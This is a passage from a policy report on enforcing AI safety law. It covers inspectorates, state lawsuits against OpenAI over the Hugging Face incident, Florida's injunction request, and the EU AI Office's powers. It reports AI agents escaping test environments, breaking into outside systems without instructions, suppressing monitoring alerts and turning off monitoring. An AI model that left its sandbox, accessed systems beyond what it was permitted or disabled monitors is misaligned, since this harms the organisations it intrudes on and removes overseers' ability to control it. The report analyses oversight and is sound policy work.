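This is unusually good evidence, but a sample of 409 pairs leaves a lot of uncertainty about the size of the effects. The study also can't separate the effects of a fine, an inspector's advice, and making managers think about safety for a day. Employers in the comparison group all knew that an inspector might come, so the study measured the effect of a visit. The effect of having an inspectorate at all could be larger.

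The result transfers to AI only loosely. Cal/OSHA's inspectors were looking for familiar dangers that cause many injuries each year. A dozen AI developers are too few for the same experiment, and no study could measure a fall in catastrophes that have never happened. A regulator might be able to measure near misses instead, such as AI agents reaching a network that should have been closed to them, if developers reported them reliably.

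Cal/OSHA is now an example of the staffing problem. The state auditor reported in 2025 that about a third of the agency's positions were vacant.

### How inspectorates fail

The US Minerals Management Service had the right to inspect the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and did so regularly. In April 2010 the well beneath it blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history.

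MMS's responsibility for offshore safety conflicted with its other job, leasing the seabed to oil companies, which paid it billions of dollars a year. It had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and it lacked the expertise to keep up with drilling in ever deeper water. Its rules didn't require the pressure test that the crew misread shortly before the blowout, or explain how to interpret it.

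Some MMS staff were also too close to the industry. The Interior Department's inspector general found that inspectors at a Louisiana office had accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from companies they oversaw. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. After the spill, the government abolished MMS and gave its safety and revenue work to separate bodies.

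A regulator can come to serve the industry it regulates, a problem known as capture, even without receiving gifts. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator asked to wait until its planned spring refuelling, and the commission settled on mid-February. Workers found a hole in the reactor's lid only after the plant shut down. The commission's own inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's finances had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

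An AI inspectorate would be vulnerable to conflicts of interest. A government that sees AI as vital to its economy or military might also ask the inspectorate to promote the industry, and the inspectorate's best staff would know that their next employer would probably be one of the companies they were inspecting. Rules that make inspectors wait before joining a developer would help, but they would also make inspectors harder to hire.

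### The strengths of attorneys general

Attorneys general can act when no specialist regulator exists. In the 1990s, no federal agency had the authority to regulate cigarettes. Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco companies in 1994, others followed, and in 1998 the companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up much of their advertising, more than a decade before Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco.

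Fifty attorneys general are also hard to capture at once, because one who takes a company's side can't stop another from suing it. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that fifteen of them demanded in a letter that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, including any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself". Such a letter doesn't give the states the records, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one can expect a court to punish it.

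### California v. OpenAI

California filed the first major state lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI. He had cleared its restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising Politico). By early September 2026 he had opened an investigation. At the end of that month he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

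His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there was more than one.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He claims the company gave his office mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

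An HSE inspector could have gone to OpenAI's offices and questioned the staff who ran the tests. Bonta had to rely on what the company chose to send, unless he asked a judge to order a fuller answer. Suing gives him access to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The suit may therefore yield useful information even if the state loses.

IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some could have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell without the details that Bonta wants.

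California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In its claim under this law, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards, missed signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It cites the attack on Hugging Face and a June 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.

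The deception argument resembles the FTC's claim about Wyndham's privacy policy, and the state can prove much of it by comparing OpenAI's statements with its records. The argument about unauthorised access may be harder to prove, because computer intrusion laws usually require someone to have acted knowingly. Courts have barely begun to consider whose knowledge counts when an AI agent breaks in without instructions.

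A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it puts anyone with an internet connection at risk and because this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value.

This comes close to a duty of reasonable care, because a court would have to weigh the danger of the tests against their benefits. It also lets the state focus on future danger, although OpenAI will probably argue that it has since fixed the problem.

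Past cases don't clearly favour either side. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids, partly because it thought this would let courts make policy for whole industries. Lead paint had also been used in a very large number of homes, while OpenAI's agents are known to have broken into only a few organisations' systems.

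California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, including by adding monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The defendants are OpenAI Group, which runs the business, the OpenAI Foundation, and up to 100 others that the state hasn't yet named.

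The order would probably matter more than the penalties. To avoid the problem the FTC had with LabMD, the state will need to specify exactly what monitoring and isolation it wants. It may not know enough to do this until OpenAI hands over more of its records.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He mentioned the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals.

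He has a point about other companies, because Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a group of nonprofits led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund has sued five AI companies under the same statute. But a company can rarely defend itself by showing that others did the same.

OpenAI's reports also create a dilemma for the state, because citing them may lead other developers to conclude that publishing similar findings only helps the people who sue them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

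No court had ruled on any of this when the lawsuit was first reported. The California Supreme Court decided in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state brings an unfair-competition case, even if it seeks penalties. If the lawsuit goes to trial, a single judge in San Francisco will probably decide whether OpenAI's test environment was good enough.

### Why California used older laws

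California passed SB 53 specifically for companies like OpenAI, but Attorney General Rob Bonta's two claims against the company rest on older statutes. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and its opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53. SB 53 could still apply indirectly, because a court can treat a breach of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies comes close to describing a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

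Bonta had good reasons not to depend on SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services had already said that OpenAI didn't have to report the hack. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, he would need to find a specific promise in it that the company failed to keep. He would need much the same evidence to prove deception, but he could also use blog posts, safety reports and other public statements.

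SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't expressly let a court order a developer to change how it tests models. The older laws carry much smaller penalties and give judges broad power to order changes, which seems to be what Bonta wants most.

Federal politics may have influenced him too, though this is speculation. Congress and the White House have been trying to override state laws on AI. A general consumer-protection statute that also covers car dealers and gyms is harder to override than one written for AI developers.

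In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects lawsuits under broad older laws may well prefer a more detailed new law, particularly if its competitors have to follow it too.

Neither of the older laws specifies in advance how a developer must isolate a test or when it must stop one, so they raise the fair-notice objection more sharply than SB 1047 would have. A win for Bonta would partly fill that gap for other developers, but many such cases settle, and a settlement would show them only what OpenAI agreed to.

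### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida went further than California by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. Attorney General James Uthmeier had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. He accused them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding its dangers. His office had begun a criminal investigation after learning that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 had used the chatbot.

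The case spent its first months in a dispute over which court should hear it. It moved from a state court in rural Highlands County to a federal court. Florida wanted it sent back, according to a July report, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

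On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the lawsuit continued. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the injunction would prohibit OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of children's data and stop the company from claiming that the product is safe and reliable.

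Uthmeier's main argument was that OpenAI had practically asked for the order, because Altman had called for the industry to slow down and AI leaders had urged governments to act. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes the motion: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and promised to resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. It replied to Florida that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, not to one company.

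OpenAI can argue that there is no emergency while training is paused. Florida can reply that an outsider should have a say because OpenAI alone decides when to resume.

The request has bigger problems. A temporary injunction should protect the rights at stake in the lawsuit, and Florida's suit is mostly about how OpenAI sells ChatGPT and treats children. A ban on training models that nobody in Florida has used goes far beyond those claims. The judge would also have to decide who could approve a model and what they should test, since Florida has no agency that does this. In effect, a county court would run a licensing system for one company, which would affect that company's users everywhere.

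News reports disagree on how far the order would go. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* cites Bloomberg Law, which describes the order as requiring approval before OpenAI launches new models. A ban on launches would let OpenAI continue training and testing, although the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A ban on development would address that danger but would be much harder to supervise.

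The court doesn't seem to have acted quickly. In October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the motion without mentioning a ruling. An HSE prohibition notice could have taken effect the day it was issued.

Florida also shows how politics can push an attorney general to act. Governor Ron DeSantis, who has made opposition to big technology companies one of his causes, appointed Uthmeier, and Uthmeier was running for election to the job that autumn (WLRN, *Florida GOP sues to block Democratic ad, but judge declines immediate ban*, 2026). Asking a court for a dramatic order against an unpopular company may help a candidate even if the judge refuses.

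In California, however, the pressure could easily be against suing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a large budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued one of those companies anyway, but a future attorney general might decide not to because the state needs the money.

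### Jury trials and agency fines

An American legislature that wanted a British-style inspectorate for AI would face a constitutional question about who can impose fines. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial in federal civil cases of the kind that common-law courts traditionally heard.

In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), two employers whose workers had died objected that OSHA had penalised them without a jury trial. The Supreme Court ruled against them. Because Congress had created safety duties that didn't exist at common law, it could let an administrative body decide whether an employer had broken them.

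In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited this principle. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. It tried the case before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held, six to three, that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury because the charge closely resembled common-law fraud and the penalty was meant to punish him. The majority left *Atlas Roofing* in place, distinguishing it because OSHA had been enforcing detailed technical standards that did not derive from the common law.

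This distinction could make a general duty harder to enforce. If Congress required AI developers to take reasonable care and let an agency fine them in its own hearings, a developer would argue that the charge was negligence, a common-law claim. It would probably have a strong case. The agency would be on safer ground if it fined a developer for breaking a specific rule, such as a requirement to stop any test within ten minutes of an escape alert. So an agency may need prescriptive rules to punish a company quickly, even in a field where such rules go out of date within months.

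*Jarkesy* has three limits. It applies only to the federal government, because the Supreme Court has never extended the Seventh Amendment to the states, though state constitutions have their own jury guarantees. It doesn't stop a federal agency from seeking the same fine in court. And it concerns penalties, not orders to stop something dangerous.

American law already lets inspectors in some industries stop dangerous work without first going to court. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out immediately, whereas an OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger has to ask a judge to close the workplace. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power for inspectors of surface mines, because the danger could justify acting before a hearing as long as the company got one soon afterwards. Congress could give AI inspectors the same power without conflicting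 with *Jarkesy*.

### New York's office and other mixed designs

A legislature can also divide enforcement between specialists who gather the evidence and lawyers who take it to court. The federal Environmental Protection Agency, for example, inspects factories and refers its largest cases to the Justice Department. In Scotland, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigates accidents, but public prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

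From 1 January 2027, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurance companies, will collect AI developers' disclosure statements and incident reports under the RAISE Act. The Attorney General will bring lawsuits to enforce the Act.

The department's experience suits it to this work. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to run cybersecurity programmes and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. It has also long supervised companies that know more about their business than it does. With reports from every large developer, the new office could notice a pattern that no single company would see, report it to the Attorney General and explain why it matters.

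However, the Act gives the office much less power than HSE or ONR has. It mainly receives documents and writes rules rather than inspecting companies, and it can't immediately ban a dangerous test. After an alarming incident report, it could ask questions and call the Attorney General, who would still need a judge to stop the tests. The office will also depend on money from a handful of companies, which are legally required to pay but will have a strong interest in keeping their payments small.

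Britain's AI Security Institute employs technical specialists who test frontier models, expertise that New York's office will have to build. But no statute lets the institute demand access to a model or halt a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

The best argument for an inspectorate is that it can act before anyone is hurt. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. An inspector who understood the late May sighting and had the power to stop the tests might have prevented the attack.

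Attorneys general already exist, and relying on them doesn't require a single agency to stay honest and well funded. They can use laws that long predate AI agents. But they learn about problems late, have to explain the technology to a judge, and may sue as much to win an election as to address a danger.

Dividing enforcement between an inspectorate and an attorney general offers some protection against each of these weaknesses, provided neither can veto the other. If MMS had been the only body able to act against an oil company, its failure would have shielded the company from enforcement. An attorney general who can sue without the inspectorate's approval gives developers a reason to take care even when the inspectorate is weak. The inspectorate should likewise be able to stop a dangerous test without first convincing the attorney general that the case is worth bringing.

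## How the EU AI Office supervises model providers

The European Commission can order changes to an AI model, take the model off the European market or fine the company that made it, and it doesn't need a court's permission first. Its AI Office can therefore use powers that American law divides among regulators, attorneys general and judges. The Office mostly asked questions in the first four months after these powers took effect.

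### The steps from dialogue to fines

The Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue, an informal discussion with a provider about how it meets its duties. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues "are not sufficient". The Office held them for a year before its enforcement powers took effect, and it planned to continue them afterwards.

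No rule sets when a dialogue should start or end, but the formal steps have legal triggers. A provider gets more rights as the consequences become more serious. These rights come from the AI Act and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026.

| Step | Trigger | Provider's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | None | Can decline, but may then receive a formal request |
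| Request for information (Article 91) | The Office needs information to check compliance | Learns the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines; can ask for more time |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | Learns what access the Commission wants and by when; can object to outside experts |
| Requested measures (Article 93) | The provider breached certain duties, or an evaluation raised serious concern about systemic risk | Can respond first, unless the matter is urgent; can offer commitments instead |
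| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Can respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules, ignored a request or refused access, intentionally or negligently | Sees the preliminary findings and the evidence; has at least 21 days to reply; can go to court |

The Office can demand information from a provider without first holding a dialogue, and the Commission can fine a provider for a breach without first ordering it to fix the breach.

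### Access for evaluators

When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand as much access as the provider's employees have. Under the procedural rules, this can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

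The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the evaluators do. This is sensible, because a provider that could read the test questions could train its next model to pass the tests.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must first consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which helps because qualified people are scarce.

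etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. OpenAI has far more experience of running such tests and still failed to contain its agents, so this will be difficult.

### Orders, commitments and emergency bans

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. So even if a provider admitted in writing that a safeguard was weak, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model before using this power to demand a better one. A separate power to order compliance covers the duties on documentation, copyright and European representatives, but doesn't mention Article 55. Article 93 doesn't make an evaluation a condition for restricting or withdrawing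 a model, even though that is a much harsher step.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can settle a case without a formal finding that it broke the rules. The Commission can reopen an AI case if the provider breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the risk changes significantly. Settlements are quick, but they don't clarify for other providers how much mitigation Article 55 requires.

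The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on releasing a model, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. A British prohibition notice can be issued without any finding of a breach. Even if the rules had been in force in July 2026, the Commission would have had trouble using this power to stop OpenAI's tests, because the Act may not cover in-house models.

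A provider might challenge the emergency power itself. The Commission based its procedural rules on two articles of the Act that let it set arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency bans.

### What happens before a fine

Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The provider can reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes, and can ask to see the evidence. It receives the documents that the findings cite, with others' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to the provider. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

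The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal request for information about the conduct, or invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Office can therefore talk to a provider for a long time without losing the chance to penalise it. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

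### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

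The Office asked two sets of questions. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and dealt with safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists what the Office wanted to know:

- how the developer protects its models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by other AI systems;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does about their recommendations;
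- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year by then, except for older models.

The Commission has not named the recipients of its safety requests. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, first said that some providers did not receive one because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them. In November she told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had written to all the main AI companies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The providers it left out may have been minor ones, but outsiders can't check without a list.

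### Simple requests and requests by decision

The Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission requests information by formal decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can fine it for refusing.

This distinction may not apply to AI models. Mondaq describes it only for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. The Office supervises these under Article 75 when the same company built both the product and the underlying model. Article 91, which covers models, doesn't make the distinction, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. A provider that ignored the August letter because of its title would therefore take a considerable risk. None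 seems to have done so, since Virkkunen says all the companies replied.

The Office can also inspect a company's premises and interview people there when it supervises an AI system, but not when it supervises a model. It might therefore be able to question OpenAI's staff in person about ChatGPT but have to rely on written questions about the model that runs it.

### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

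On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked complete information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

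Press reports in October linked the Office's requests to the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's breaches of three organisations. Bot Mutiny's blog post *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats these reports and adds that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the remarks it quotes from Virkkunen are about the Office's general questions from August. According to her later account, the Office did not ask specifically about the incidents until November, more than three months after OpenAI disclosed its role.

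*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. OpenAI has the better argument that it does not cover the company's unreleased research model. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was on the European market at the time. Both companies can answer the questions without conceding that the Act applies, and they may prefer that to a court ruling that it does.

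When Virkkunen spoke in November, the Office was still analysing the August replies. She mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, or any orders or fines against model providers.

### Staff and the Scientific Panel

According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

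The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, but a Commission official told Soares that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), by contrast, presents the expansion as already under way.

The two teams together have 72 people. If they worked only on the dozen or so providers of the most advanced models, there would be about six staff per provider, compared with about 20 per site at Britain's nuclear regulator. But they also have other work, such as the copyright questions sent to 30 or more companies. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

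A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began and that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair.

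The panel's alerts can trigger an evaluation, and its members can serve as evaluators, but it can't demand documents itself. The Office first decides whether a request to a provider is necessary and proportionate, according to SpringLex's copy of the panel's rules (*Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*, 2025). If the panel suspected the Office of being too lenient, it would therefore need the Office's help to get the evidence.

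### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

The Office's approach resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators do most of their work at the base, where they persuade and advise. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

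Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when a regulator has severe sanctions in reserve, as long as it also has milder ones. A regulator that could only close a company down would rarely dare to, and the company would know that. The AI Act does well by this standard because it provides several steps between talking with a provider and imposing a ban.

The theory depends on repeated dealings, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a provider can save an amount g by skipping a safety measure. If the regulator finds out, it switches to strict supervision, which costs the provider an extra c every year from the next year on. The provider gives each year's costs a fraction δ of the weight it gives the previous year's, and the regulator finds out with probability q. Skipping the measure doesn't pay if

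g < q × c × δ / (1 − δ).

If g is €50 million, c is €10 million and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is €90 million when the regulator is certain to discover cheating, so the provider should comply. With a 50% chance of discovery, it falls to €45 million and cheating is profitable. A provider racing to release its next model might care less about later years, which means a lower δ. With a δ of 0.8, cheating would be profitable even if discovery were certain, because the future cost would be only €40 million.

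The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. A provider has much less reason to cooperate if the Office often fails to notice when the provider doesn't. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to forgive companies that correct their behavior. Forgiveness shortens the period of strict supervision, so the chance of discovery matters even more.

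British inspectors worked in much this way long before the theory was named. *Law as Last Resort* (2002), Keith Hawkins's study of how HSE inspectors decide whether to prosecute, found that they saw their job as getting hazards fixed. Prosecuting took a lot of time and could spoil their relationship with an employer they would have to visit again, so they mostly reserved it for serious accidents and for employers who repeatedly or deliberately ignored them. Hawkins explained why inspectors behaved this way but did not establish whether more prosecutions would have saved lives.

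HSE inspectors can wait to prosecute partly because they can quickly stop dangerous work with a prohibition notice. The AI Office has no equally quick way to stop a test. Prosecuting mainly after serious accidents would also be a poor policy for AI, because the aim is to prevent the first catastrophe.

### Inspections with and without penalties

Research on workplace safety gives some support to a tougher approach. In a 2016 review of studies on safety enforcement, Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. They graded the evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies.

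This doesn't prove that penalties cause the difference, because inspectors usually impose none when they find little wrong, and a workplace with few problems has less room to improve. The randomised trial of Californian inspections couldn't isolate the effect of penalties either. Still, the review makes it hard to argue that friendly visits alone are enough.

It is less clear what this means for a company like Google or OpenAI. The studies mostly cover ordinary employers, where even a small fine can surprise managers into paying attention. Frontier developers already employ people to think about safety, so a fine would have to change how much weight executives give to those people's advice.

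### Whether early restraint is a mistake

A cooperative start has advantages in a field this new. The Office knows less about these models than the providers do, and engineers may speak more openly in a discussion than in a reply that lawyers have checked. A court could also overturn an early fine based on a misunderstanding, and that defeat would weaken the Office for years. Mätzler, who dealt with the Office on behalf of providers, describes its approach before August as very cooperative and says it had "done its homework".

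SaferAI and other groups warned of the opposite danger in a letter to the Commission's leaders in July 2026. They urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". If the Office accepts vague answers in those months, it will have trouble convincing providers later that it has become strict.

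The period before August offers some evidence for this view. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official said the larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even the training data summary that the Act requires. Some smaller ones had been more forthcoming. In August, when fines were possible, all the companies answered. Dialogue probably works better now that the Office has enforcement powers, although it must still show that it is willing to use them.

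The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, suggests that the lack of fines so far is a poor guide to later enforcement. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after it opened the case. That pace would be slow for AI, because a provider may replace a model several times in two years.

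The evidence so far suggests that the Office was right to begin with questions. It sent the August requests quickly but was slower to ask about the summer's incidents. The case for restraint will weaken once the Office has analysed the replies. If they reveal a clear breach by a company that understood its duty, the Office will have little left to learn by talking, and a formal proceeding would make the limit clear to every other provider.

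### Pressure from Washington

The companies that the Office supervises most closely are mainly American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission therefore has to consider tariffs and other retaliation when deciding whether to fine an AI provider, even though the Act doesn't list trade among the factors that determine a fine.

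This pressure doesn't always work, since the Commission announced the Google fine anyway. But its effect on AI enforcement would be hard to detect. A Commission that wanted to avoid a trade dispute could hold one more dialogue, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its reasons were technical or political.

The American government also influences which models Europeans can use. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June 2026 to comply with an American national security order. Virkkunen responded by calling for cooperation on powerful models. A threat to remove a model from the European market is weaker if the American government may remove it first. The American government might even forbid a provider to hand over model weights that European authorities demand.

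European businesses would also object to losing a model they depend on. For the most widely used models, withdrawal is therefore the least believable threat in the Office's pyramid, and the steps below it matter more.

### A regulator with few companies to supervise

The Office will deal with the same few companies year after year. This lets it learn how each one works and treat each provider according to its record. It also means that one hostile case could damage a relationship the Office depends on for information, and that staff may come to see problems as the providers do.

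Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. They proposed bringing in a public interest group as a third party. It would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and be able to bring its own case if the regulator failed to act. The AI Act gives civil society groups a much smaller role. They sit on an advisory forum, but they have no right to see what a provider tells the Office in a dialogue, and they can't use the complaints channel for model providers.

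The Commission could give outsiders more information, without a new law, by publishing the names of the companies it questions and a summary of each set of questions. It has done this under the Digital Services Act. On 2 December 2026 it said that it had sent requests about apps that create fake nude images to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

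## Fines, orders and other sanctions

The European Commission can fine a large AI developer hundreds of millions of euros, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The deterrent effect of either penalty depends on how much the developer saves by breaching its duties and how likely it is to be caught.

### When a fine deters

The standard economic account begins with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that offenders weigh their gain from an offence against the punishment they can expect, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the gain is g, the fine is f and the probability of punishment is p, a breach doesn't pay when

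p × f > g.

Suppose a developer saves $50 million by skipping a safeguard, and the state punishes one in five such breaches. To deter the breach, the fine has to exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2), because a fine of $50 million would let the developer keep the saving four times out of five.

A government can't reliably save money on inspectors by catching few offenders and fining them enormously, even though a bigger fine costs almost nothing to impose. In *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell review reasons for this, including that many offenders couldn't pay.

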